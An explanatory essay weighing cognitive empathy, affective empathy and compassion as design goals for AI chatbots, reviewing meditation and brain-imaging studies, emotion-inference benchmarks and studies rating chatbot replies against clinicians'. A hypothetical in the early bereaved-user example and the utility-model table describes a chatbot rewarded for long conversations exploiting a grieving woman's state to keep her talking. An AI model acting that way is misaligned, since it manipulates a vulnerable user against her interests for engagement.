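# Which component of empathy AI systems should be built to have

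## The three components of empathy

Empathy is the capacity to understand, share and respond to what another person feels. The philosopher Theodor Lipps brought the German term *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", from aesthetics into psychology in 1903, and the psychologist Edward Titchener translated it as "empathy" in 1909. Researchers have since used the word for different things, including correctly guessing what someone thinks, coming to share someone's mood, and wanting to comfort a person in trouble. These usually occur together in daily life, so using one word for all of them causes little confusion there.

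Using the single word "empathy" causes more trouble in artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine might have one part of empathy and lack the others. A developer who sets out to build it therefore has to decide which parts to build. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already answer people who write about illness, divorce and death, and their developers can shape those answers.

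### What the terms mean

Cognitive empathy is correctly inferring what another person thinks and feels, without necessarily feeling anything oneself. Psychologists also call it perspective-taking, mentalizing or theory of mind. Affective empathy is feeling what another person feels because they feel it. Compassion is concern for another person's welfare that motivates one to help, whether or not one shares their feeling. For example, a father whose small daughter is terrified of the bath drain can have compassion without affective empathy. He isn't afraid of the drain, but he wants her to stop being afraid.

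The neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025) repeats a stricter definition of affective empathy in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, a review of two decades of work. Under this definition, a person empathizes when she is in an emotional state, the state resembles another person's, observing or imagining that person brought it about, and she knows that the other person is its source. If she meets the first three conditions but doesn't know the source, she is experiencing emotional contagion, which Singer and Klimecki-Lenz (2014) describe in *Empathy and compassion* as a precursor of empathy already present in babies.

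Personal distress is discomfort at another person's suffering, with a focus on easing one's own discomfort. It often begins as affective empathy. Klimecki and Singer (2017), in *The Compassionate Brain*, describe a person who shares another's suffering almost as if it were happening to her, feels terrible, and wants to get away. Someone who cuts short a hospital visit because he cannot bear the patient's suffering is in this state. Sympathy is the least precise of these terms. Singer lists it as another name for compassion, but in ordinary speech a person can feel sympathy without intending to help, whereas compassion includes the motive to help.

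Researchers disagree about which of these count as empathy. Singer counts only the sharing of feelings, and treats mentalizing as a separate ability and compassion as a different response to suffering. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) follows a wider usage in which empathy has a cognitive, an affective and a motivational component, the last being roughly compassion. The psychologist Paul Bloom criticises empathy under a narrow definition close to Singer's. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since all of them recognise the same phenomena, but it affects how the evidence should be read. When Singer's laboratory reports that "empathy training" made people feel worse, the finding concerns affective empathy and is not evidence against the other two components.

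### A bereaved user

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her father died on Tuesday, and asks for help with slides that are due on Friday.

A system with only cognitive empathy would understand the message well. It would infer that she is grieving and probably short of sleep, and perhaps that she is afraid to ask her manager for more time or that the slides are the one thing this week she can still control. Its response would then depend on what its developer had rewarded. If it had been rewarded for finishing tasks, it would produce the slides without asking her unnecessary questions. If it had been rewarded for long conversations, the same understanding of her grief would help it keep her typing past midnight.

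A system with affective empathy alone would enter a state that resembles hers or works like it. Because it would have little idea why she is upset, its state would be closer to emotional contagion. It would also not be trying to make anything better for her. It might respond with a lament of its own and leave her slides undone. Or it might change the subject because that is the quickest way out of a bad state, which would be the machine's version of personal distress.

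A system with only compassion would try to do her good but have only a crude idea of what would be good for her. It might refuse to work on the slides and tell her to rest, when the unfinished slides are keeping her awake. Most people who have been bereaved have had this kind of help from a well-meaning relative.

### Evidence that the parts separate in people

The example assumes that the components of empathy can occur separately. In humans they do, though the evidence is better for some pairs of components than for others.

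Cognitive and affective empathy are fairly distinct. Singer's group developed a video task, the EmpaToM, that measures both in the same person, along with compassion. Emotional videos activate the anterior insula and the anterior middle cingulate cortex, two regions that also respond to the unpleasantness of one's own pain. Inferring a speaker's thoughts activates a different network, which includes the temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex. Singer reports no significant correlation between the two abilities across individuals, so people who share feelings strongly tend not to be better at working out what others think. Differences among clinical groups also support the distinction. Autistic people tend to have difficulty inferring mental states, but they show no deficit in sharing feelings once researchers control for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own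 emotions. People with psychopathy show roughly the reverse pattern.

Training also affects compassion and the ability to infer mental states separately. In the ReSource project, a nine-month study of 332 people new to meditation, Singer and her colleagues taught attention, care and perspective-taking in separate three-month modules. Compassion rose most after the care module, and accuracy about other minds rose most after the perspective-taking module. A later randomized trial, *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, found that app-based practice changed empathy and compassion on the EmpaToM task but did not change the inference of mental states.

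Affective empathy and compassion are harder to separate, because both are emotional responses to the same suffering. The idea that they differ in the brain comes partly from scans that Singer's laboratory made of Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former molecular biologist. During the scans, he thought of neglected children he had seen in a documentary about an orphanage. When he generated compassion for them, activity rose in regions usually associated with reward and positive feeling, and he reported warmth and concern. When he only shared their pain, the pain-related network became active and he reported severe distress, which he could relieve only by turning to compassion. Results from one expert with decades of practice in a tradition that teaches this distinction prove little, but they gave the researchers a hypothesis to test on beginners.

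Two training studies followed. In *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues (2013) compared 28 women who learned loving-kindness meditation with 30 who learned a memory technique. Each group trained for one six-hour day and practiced further in evening classes and at home. The meditators pictured someone they loved and cultivated warmth toward that person, then extended it to themselves, a neutral person, someone in difficulty and finally strangers. Before and after the course, both groups lay in a brain scanner and watched 24 short silent clips, half of people in distress and half of everyday activities. After each clip they rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings from 0 to 10.

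In the compassion group, positive feelings rose for both kinds of clip. Negative feelings did not change, although the researchers had predicted they would fall. The women were still troubled by the suffering but now felt warmth as well. Activity increased in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the putamen, the pallidum and part of the midbrain, regions that earlier research had linked to affection and reward.

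In the second study, *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (Klimecki, Singer and colleagues, 2014), the same people practised both empathy and compassion. For about a week, they practised feeling the suffering of others as if it were their own, with sentences such as "I share your pain". They then practised compassion for a week. A control group learned the memory technique throughout, and everyone watched the clips in the scanner at the start, middle and end. After the week of sharing pain, participants reported more empathy and more negative feeling, and activity rose in the anterior insula and the anterior middle cingulate cortex. Even the clips of ordinary life now seemed worse to them. The week of compassion practice returned negative feeling to its starting level and raised positive feeling above its own. It also increased activity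 in a network that included the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which the paper describes as not overlapping with the first.

These results are striking, but the studies were small. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* lists the 2014 experiment as non-randomized, with 25 women in the emotional training and 28 in the memory group, and notes that the amount of practice did not correlate with any outcome. One would expect a correlation if practice caused the effects, though a sample of 25 could easily miss it. Compassion training also always came second, so mood may have partly recovered on its own. The 2013 study partly addresses this concern, because positive feeling rose without any empathy training beforehand. But the experimenters encouraged the women to use their new skill during the final scan, so the ratings may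 show what people can do on request more than how they had changed.

Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, tested this more strictly. They randomly assigned 57 people to four weeks of compassion meditation, a saline nasal spray presented as a compassion-enhancing hormone, or only hearing stories of people who suffer. They asked the meditators not to meditate in the scanner, but responses in the medial orbitofrontal cortex still rose more in the meditators than in those who only heard the stories. The difference between the meditators and the fake-hormone group appeared only at a lenient statistical threshold, and the researchers concluded that expectation explains part of the effect.

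Another finding conflicts with the claim of two non-overlapping networks. *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering* reports a meta-analysis of 16 brain-imaging studies that consistently linked compassion to the anterior insula, which is central to the supposed empathy network, but not to the orbitofrontal cortex. This may be because few of the studies used loving-kindness meditation. For now, the evidence that practice in sharing pain lowers people's mood and practice in compassion raises it looks stronger than the evidence that the two rely on separate brain networks.

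The evidence comparing the effects of compassion and affective empathy on behaviour is incomplete. *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011) measured helping in a treasure hunt played for real money, in which people could use scarce keys to open gates for another player. Helping increased after compassion training but not after memory training. No group practised sharing pain, so the experiment doesn't show whether affective empathy would have led to less helping or more.

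### What it means for a machine to have a component

If two capacities can separate in a human brain, that is some reason to think they are different jobs, but it doesn't establish how a computer program would do either job or what would count as doing it. A system may have the expression, the function or the feeling of compassion, for example. The *expression* is the outward signs, such as telling a grieving woman "I am so sorry about your father", which a condolence card can carry without having the function or the feeling. A system has the *function* if something in it does the work compassion does in a person, so that the woman's welfare affects what the system chooses, including in choices she will never see. It has the *feeling* if there is something it is like for the system to be concerned about her.

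The distinction between function and feeling affects each component differently. Cognitive empathy is almost entirely functional, in people as well as machines, because an estimate of someone's state can be correct regardless of any feeling that accompanies it. Compassion combines warmth and concern with a motive, and a machine could have something that functions as that motive even if it felt no warmth. Affective empathy is the difficult case because its definition requires a feeling. A machine that feels nothing can have at most a counterpart, an internal state that tracks the user's and changes the machine's behaviour as a shared feeling would.

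Tagesson and Stenseke grant that current AI systems can, to a degree, identify emotions and produce empathic signals, but they doubt that AI can share experience, since it "reasonably does not feel anything". They dispute the argument, which they attribute to a 2023 article by the psychologist Perry, that artificial empathy fails because people stop valuing it when they learn its source. They reply that a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child believes in it. The reply is reasonable, but the parent's empathy is valuable to a doubting child largely because it changes what the parent does. The example therefore supports valuing empathy for its function, and is a weaker defense of a system that only produces the right words.

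The design question is mostly about expression and function. Developers can read what a system writes and test what it chooses, but no accepted test shows whether it feels anything. Whether the woman gets usable slides by Friday also depends on the system's words and choices. If machines did feel, their suffering would matter morally, but that is a separate question from how well they treat her.

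### A simple model

A small formula makes the functional versions of the three components easier to keep apart. It is a simplification: it reduces a person's welfare to one number, it considers only one other person, and a language model need not contain anything that looks like it. Suppose that an agent picks the action *a* that maximises

U_own(a) + w × Û_other(a)

U_own(a) is how good the action is by the agent's own goals. Û_other(a) is the agent's estimate of how good the action is for the other person, and the weight w is how much that estimate counts. Cognitive empathy is the accuracy of Û_other. Compassion is a positive w. An agent with w = 0 is indifferent to the other person, and an agent with a negative w is malicious.

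In this version of the earlier example of the bereaved user, the chatbot's own goal is a long conversation. It has three possible replies, with invented scores.

| Reply | U_own | True value for her | A mistaken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the slides and offer to word a request for more time | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Decline the slides and tell her to rest | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Keep her talking about her father | 3 | 1 | 1 |

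With w = 0, the system keeps her talking however well it understands her, because 3 is the highest score in the first column. With w = 1 and accurate estimates, the totals are 7, 2 and 4, so the system drafts her slides. Drafting the slides beats prolonging the conversation only if 1 + 6w is greater than 3 + w, which means w must exceed 0.4. Compassion in this model is therefore a matter of degree, and how much of it a system needs depends on how strongly its other goals conflict with the user's interests.

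It can also be hard to see from outside. If the system's own goal were changed to finishing tasks, so that drafting the slides scored 4 by that goal, a wholly indifferent system would draft them too. Its reply could be identical to a compassionate system's. An observer can detect the weight w in choices where the system's goals and the user's good diverge.

Affective empathy enters the formula through the agent's own value, which can be written as U_own(a) = R(a) − k × D(a). Here R(a) is the value of the action by the agent's other goals, D(a) is how much of her distress the agent still registers after the action, and k is how strongly that distress weighs on it. An agent with a large k has a reason to help even if w is zero, because relieving her distress relieves its own. But personal distress appears here too, because the agent gains just as much from any reply that stops her distress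 from reaching it, such as a brisk change of subject or an early goodbye. A positive w gives the agent no such reason to avoid her distress, because Û_other estimates how she will fare, including after she has closed the window.

The last column of the table shows the effect of concern without understanding. The system estimates that rest would do her the most good. At w = 1 it tells her to rest, and a larger w only widens the margin in favor of rest. No value of w leads this system to draft the slides.

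## Cognitive empathy: inferring what a person feels

Inferring from a message that someone is upset takes a chain of guesses, whether a person or a machine does it. With the woman whose father died on Tuesday, the chain starts from the cues in her text: the death, the Friday deadline, and her request for help with slides rather than comfort. The reader then guesses what her situation is and what she wants from it, perhaps to keep a new job or to have her evenings free for her family. From there the reader can estimate what she feels and what the feeling is about, and then what would help her.

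Psychologists call the link between a situation and a feeling appraisal, which is a person's evaluation of an event in light of her goals and beliefs. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with Amy, a student who wants to attend the local state college rather than the private one her parents prefer. The state college rejects her. She feels bad because the outcome goes against her goal, but which bad feeling she has depends on a further appraisal. She is frustrated if she thinks she could have influenced the decision, and disappointed if she thinks admission is mostly luck. An observer can also infer a goal from a feeling, so someone who sees Amy delighted by a letter from the state college can tell which college she wanted.

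A chatbot usually has to reason in both directions at once, because users seldom state their goals or appraisals. The bereaved woman may feel guilty if she thinks she should have visited sooner, angry if she blames the hospital, or relieved that a long illness is over. The chatbot also has to guess what she needs separately from what she feels, because people with the same grief can want different things from it. One may want her slides finished, and another may want to be asked about her father.

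### Where the inference goes wrong

The text sometimes leaves out the decisive fact. If the woman and her father had not spoken for ten years, a reader couldn't tell from her message, so it is sensible to keep several readings open or to ask. Irony causes a different problem because the cue is in the text but misleading. "Perfect timing as always, Dad" could be bitter or fond. Cultures also differ in how openly people complain, and many people in distress hide it on purpose.

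Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on hidden emotions, using scenarios in Chinese and English. Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones. In English, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 60% to 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on hidden emotions, at 38%. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without suggesting anything better, and the colleague asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the colleague's emotion as grievance, but the answer key gave aversion or dissatisfaction. By that key, the models mistook restrained hostility for hurt, but the key is debatable, since a person in that position might well feel both.

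All nine models, including those from American companies, identified hidden emotions better in Chinese than in English. The study uses Chinese to represent cultures that communicate more implicitly and English to represent those that communicate more explicitly. But that difference should not make a model trained largely on English do worse in English, so the gap may have as much to do with how the scenarios translate between the two languages.

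The models also inferred distress that wasn't there. When a user complained about stress at work but mentioned looking forward to a holiday, several models rated the user as being at raised risk of a crisis.

### Scores on tests written for people

Models do much better when a story supplies everything the reader needs. Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,280 questions about characters in such stories and put them to 567 people and three models. For the stories about goals and control, participants and models chose among four emotions. The average participant agreed with the majority of the others 64% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority 62% of the time. Claude did better than the average participant at inferring whether a character felt in control (87% against 73%) and worse at inferring whether the character felt safe (61% against 70%). Prompting the models to reason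 step by step raised their agreement with people by about seven percentage points.

This study counts an answer as correct if it matches what most people would say about an invented character. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) reports that the models it tested, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, could connect emotions with whether an event helped someone's goals, but struggled to connect them reliably with who was accountable. In the bereaved woman's case, guilt and anger differ in whether she holds herself or someone else accountable.

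*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) makes the boldest claim of superiority. The researchers gave psychological tests to six small and five large language models between June and November 2024. Three of the tests concern cognitive empathy. Test-takers explain why a character said something untrue or misleading (the Strange Stories), identify what someone in a given situation would feel (the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding), and identify the emotion in a picture of a person's eyes (the SEE-48). For affective empathy, the researchers used the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which respondents report their own emotional reactions.

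| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 (British eight-year-olds, the best group) |
| Emotional Understanding | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (psychology students) |
| SEE-48, average | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 (master's students) |
| Toronto questionnaire | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | about 44.5 (psychology students) |

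Williams and Rosman's table doesn't fully support their conclusion that large models consistently outperformed humans on cognitive empathy. The Strange Stories comparison groups were all children, so the perfect scores don't show that the models outperform adults. On the situational test, only GPT-4o clearly outperformed the students. Its lead on the eyes test was not statistically significant, while Gemini recognised happiness 6% of the time.

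The low scores on the Toronto questionnaire are harder to interpret. People can consult their feelings when they answer such a questionnaire, but researchers still dispute how well the answers measure shared feeling, as Williams and Rosman acknowledge. A model's answers depend on how its developer trained it to describe itself. Instructing it to play a warm-hearted nurse would probably raise its score without changing anything else about the system. Five of the eleven models scored zero, which looks more like a refusal to claim feelings than a measurement of them. The questionnaire can show how a model describes itself, but neither a high score nor a low one is good evidence of whether it has affective empathy.

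Tests with right and wrong answers avoid this problem, which is why Lv and colleagues prefer them for machines. However, while a psychologist takes a student's score as a sign of how the student reads people outside the test, the same inference about a model needs separate evidence. Published tests and their answers may also appear in a model's training data.

### Judging other people's empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) uses 200 real text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Three experts, hundreds of lay people and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the supporter's replies on 21 questions, such as whether the reply encouraged the other person to say more.

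The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of experts reached a median of 0.58. Gemini, which stood in for the three similar models, reached 0.60 with the experts' median rating. Lay raters reached only 0.33 in the paper's results table, although its discussion section gives 0.20. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts rated the remark dismissive, while one lay rater took it as validating. Gemini also had trouble with dismissiveness, and its agreement with the experts on that question was its lowest, at 0.17.

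Here the models judged the supporter's wording, which is a narrower task than inferring what the other person feels. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Groh describes the skill as "identifying the grammar and idioms of empathic expression". A system could be good at that and still misread the person it is talking to.

### Newer models and real conversations

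*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can infer what a person felt. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as money, friends and hobbies, and marked shifts in their own mood using a list of 20 emotion words. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted those marks turn by turn. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed emotions, ten models scored between 0.13 and 0.14 and the other scored 0.11. With partial credit for near misses, such as "nervous" for "jittery", the best score was 0.28.

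A score of 13% can understate how often a model was right about a feeling, because marking was optional and a correct guess about an unmarked mood counted as an error. A human reader of the same transcripts might also score low. Still, the models' scores were far below the perfect scores on the Strange Stories, and the newest flagships were hardly better than cheaper models.

The benchmark also tests the last step, inferring what the person needs. For each turn, the models predicted which of three replies the participant preferred. Opus 4.7 did best, choosing correctly between pairs of replies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced rankings that on average had a slight negative correlation with the participants' own. The participants had written one of the three replies themselves, so some models may have ranked the machine-written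 replies higher because they were more fluent. Across models, skill at naming emotions was only weakly related to skill at predicting the preferred reply.

### The case for building this component alone

A developer who builds only cognitive empathy avoids the known drawbacks of affective empathy. A system with nothing like shared distress can answer the thousandth frightened message as carefully as the first, and Williams and Rosman count this lack of emotional fatigue as an advantage. There is no obvious reason to give a machine the low mood that practice in sharing pain produced in Singer's volunteers. The developer also doesn't need to claim that the machine feels anything. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a protocol for a review of the field, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so requiring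 an AI system to feel holds it to a stricter standard.

The best argument for cognitive empathy is that its accuracy can be checked, but this argument depends on choosing the right standard. Gandhi and colleagues compared models with majority opinion, the Northwestern team compared them with experts, and Lubrano and colleagues compared them with the person concerned. These standards can give different results. In some of the Northwestern conversations, the people seeking support also rated how understood they felt. On six of the nine such questions, lay raters matched those self-ratings better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that they matched because lay raters and support-seekers were both generous. Even so, a developer should give the most weight to the person's own flawed report, because she is the one the system is meant to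 understand.

Williams and Rosman's further claim that a machine of this kind runs no risk of bias is much less convincing. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which the level of empathic support from language models varied systematically between demographic groups, and a system that never tires can still misread the same people every time. Even an accurate understanding of what someone feels can be used to defraud them as well as to care for them.

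### The attunement objection

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) accepts that AI may become quite good at cognitive empathy but argues that this is not enough for medical care. In its account, an empathizing clinician imagines what this moment is like for this patient, and her own emotional response guides her attention to what matters in it, whereas a machine can only apply general representations to a particular case. The paper links attunement to three benefits: patients disclose more to a physician who seems attuned to them, are more likely to follow treatment if they trust a physician who seems worried when they are, and cope better with a cancer diagnosis when they feel accompanied.

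*Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* (Currie, 2026) summarises two other accounts that put affect first. The primatologist Frans de Waal holds that the emotional component supplies the motivation, and that without it we would be as disconnected as Mr. Spock. The philosopher Olivia Bailey holds that one must feel something oneself to make sense of another person's emotion in the way she calls "humane understanding".

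If the objection is that accurate inference depends on shared feeling, the evidence is mostly against it. Montemayor and colleagues themselves describe psychopathic patients as very good at cognitive empathy, and Singer found no significant correlation between sharing feelings and inferring thoughts. The models' good results on fully described stories also count against it. Their poor results on hidden emotions and live conversations fit the objection better, but a lack of context would explain those too.

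Lv and colleagues describe a user who cooked an anniversary dinner for her husband, who came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a menu of options. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, recognized that she was hurt because he could remember a colleague's occasion and forget hers. Nobody has shown that Doubao feels more than GPT-5 does, so the difference doesn't support the idea that only shared feeling could make a model more attentive to what matters to a user.

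The argument about disclosure is stronger. Montemayor and colleagues give the example of a patient who says anxiously that her headache "just kept coming back" and waits to see how the doctor responds before she says more. If the doctor doesn't seem attuned to her, she never says the rest, and no skill at inference can recover it. None of the tests above could detect this failure, because each gives the model a finished text. In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, Lantos similarly objects that assessments of brief written exchanges leave out the work of interpreting a patient over months of care.

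However, the benefit does seem to depend on what the patient perceives. Montemayor and colleagues concede that the person giving empathy needs no particular inner experience, so long as the patient feels that someone is following her. They object that a machine that gives this impression misleads her, but this objection concerns honesty rather than the accuracy of the machine's inferences. The impression also matters more in some jobs than in others. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes a care assistant, which mainly has to help, from therapy, where feeling truly cared for may be essential. Montemayor and colleagues expect the clinical benefits to be smaller when patients know they are talking to a machine, but say that this still needs testing. A useful trial would compare what patients leave out when they describe their symptoms to a chatbot and to a physician.

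## Studies that rated chatbots as more empathetic than clinicians

Tests of cognitive empathy measure whether a model correctly identifies what people think and feel. Other studies have people rate how empathetic a model's replies seem, usually alongside replies from doctors or nurses. These studies measure only expressed empathy, meaning its outward signs. They are the main source of the claim that chatbots are already more empathetic than clinicians.

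### The first comparison

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly selected 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer strangers' medical questions for free. They put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three clinicians scored the "empathy or bedside manner" of each reply from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a physician or ChatGPT had written it. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', according to a later review of such studies, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025).

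The forum setting probably explains part of the gap. The physicians were anonymous volunteers writing to people they would never treat, and they had no obligation to be thorough or warm. The raters were also clinicians rather than the patients who had asked the questions. Clinicians can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but the person with the symptom may have cared more about something else in it.

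### Fifteen studies pooled

Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, published up to November 2024, that compared chatbots with human health professionals on questions from real patients. In 13 of the 15, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher on empathy. Thirteen studies had data that the reviewers could pool. In the pooled data, chatbots scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher on empathy than the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20.

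A difference of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen chatbot reply has about a 73% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. The reviewers translate this into roughly two points on a ten-point scale, which is correct if ratings on that scale have a standard deviation of about 2.3. All the pooled studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are several generations old. The difference was 1.03 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-3.5, and the confidence interval for GPT-3.5 included zero.

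The results ranged from GPT-4 beating a hospital's patient relations officers by 2.08 standard deviations in answering complaints to dermatologists beating GPT-3.5 by 0.99. I², a standard measure of inconsistency, was 97%, which means that almost all the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of 0.87 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any particular clinic.

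Some of the variation may come from how well the clinician knew the patient. Professionals answered their own patients, with the medical records at hand, in only two of the 15 studies. One was the dermatology study, in which the humans led by 0.99. In the other, on messages to an internal medicine practice, GPT-4 led by 0.48, about half the average. Two studies are too few to settle whether familiarity explains the difference, but these two come closest to ordinary practice.

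The other study that favored humans was also in dermatology. It used transcripts of live chats to compare dermatologists with Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Coders counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion. The dermatologists made more overall, although the model made more compassionate ones. The researchers suggested that the model fell short because nobody had told it to use empathic language. But Howcroft and colleagues note that the other studies didn't give their chatbots that instruction either, and those chatbots mostly outscored the clinicians.

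The quality of the measurements is a larger problem. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, most of them a single question. The other study used the CARE scale, a ten-item questionnaire about consultations with scores from 10 to 50. GPT-3.5 scored 1.38 points higher than neurologists, a standardized difference of 0.15 and the smallest chatbot lead of any pooled study. The validated scale might explain the small lead, but the study used only four patient emails, so the choice of emails or neurologists could equally explain it.

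The reviewers judged nine of the 15 studies to be at moderate risk of bias and six at serious risk. Four of the studies took their questions from Reddit, whose users often write in desperation after failing to get timely care. In others, a human expert screened the model's output and blocked unsafe replies, so the ratings partly reflect the expert's work. In every study, the raters had neither asked nor answered the questions.

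### When readers know who wrote the reply

Most of these studies hid the author from the raters, but a clinic would have to tell patients that a machine wrote the reply. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of the text from the effect of its stated author. They took 65 of the questions that Ayers and colleagues had used, with both replies to each, and recruited people online in the United States. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants who had actually written the reply and told others the opposite. The final sample was 1,454 people, after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks.

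| Mean empathy rating | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The text of a reply affected its rating about three times as much as the label did. The chatbot's replies scored about one point higher than the physicians', regardless of who readers believed had written them. Believing that a physician had written a reply added about 0.3 points, whether the reply came from a physician or the chatbot. Correctly labelled chatbot replies still scored higher than correctly labelled physician replies, by 3.30 to 2.58.

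The label effect may be less certain than it looks from those averages. The researchers dropped anyone who couldn't correctly name the stated author, which left 978 people who believed the author was a physician and 476 who believed it was a chatbot. If the chatbot label was harder to believe or remember, the people who remained in that group may differ from those who were dropped.

Other experiments also found that labelling replies as AI-written lowers their ratings, but by differing amounts. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* describes nine studies by Anat Perry, the critic of artificial empathy, and her colleagues. Their 6,282 participants read AI-written replies and found them less empathetic if they believed a chatbot had written them. Howcroft and colleagues cite an experiment on online support chats in which the machine's advantage disappeared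 once users knew a machine was involved. But Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that AI replies kept their advantage after disclosure, even when compared with those of trained crisis responders. Their 556 participants were judging replies to someone else, and may have found a machine's authorship easier to overlook because they weren't the ones in need of comfort.

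Ratings also don't show whether people would ask a machine for comfort. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between human and AI replies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first of four studies, participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, 148 people described six experiences of their own, chose a source for each, and later received replies written for them.

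In all four studies by Wenger and colleagues, people chose to hear from the human between 57% and 62% of the time, but then rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues report that the clinicians in the original AskDocs comparison preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 cases. Those clinicians chose between two anonymous texts, while Wenger's participants chose whom to hear from before seeing any text.

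The preference for humans was modest, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead in ratings was much smaller against better human writers. On a seven-point scale, it led undergraduate research assistants by 0.83 points, but led people selected for their highly empathetic replies or trained as crisis responders by 0.18. Its lead was 0.26 in the study of people's own experiences, where the human writers were strangers recruited online. The AI had no robust lead over the best human writers on how connected readers felt to the responder or how authentic the reply felt.

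None of the human writers knew the people they were comforting. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says he might accept less skilful empathy from his best friend for the sake of that connection. Wenger adds that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. Their experiments didn't test that situation, because they always offered both human and AI empathy.

### Length and haste

Chatbots tend to write longer answers than doctors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to questions about medicines, the median answer was 77 words long for physicians and 186 for the chatbot. Length can make a reply seem caring before one reads it closely. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, plastic surgeons and their colleagues answered questions about breast reconstruction, as did ChatGPT in a full and a brief version, and medical students rated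 the answers. ChatGPT's answers scored significantly higher when both versions were combined, but the brief answers alone did not score significantly higher (p = 0.125).

That result doesn't prove that length was the whole advantage. The study was small, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. A shorter answer also has less room for sympathy, explanation and advice, and readers may have been responding to any of these. Finding out which mattered requires looking at what the replies contain.

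Ruben and colleagues did this with the 65 pairs of replies in their experiment. Eleven research assistants, who did not know that AI was involved, scored each reply for 13 features on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Here are the average scores for some of the features.

| Feature | Chatbot | Physician | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | 1.82 |
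| Personalized, shows active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Validates emotion or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassures | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | none |

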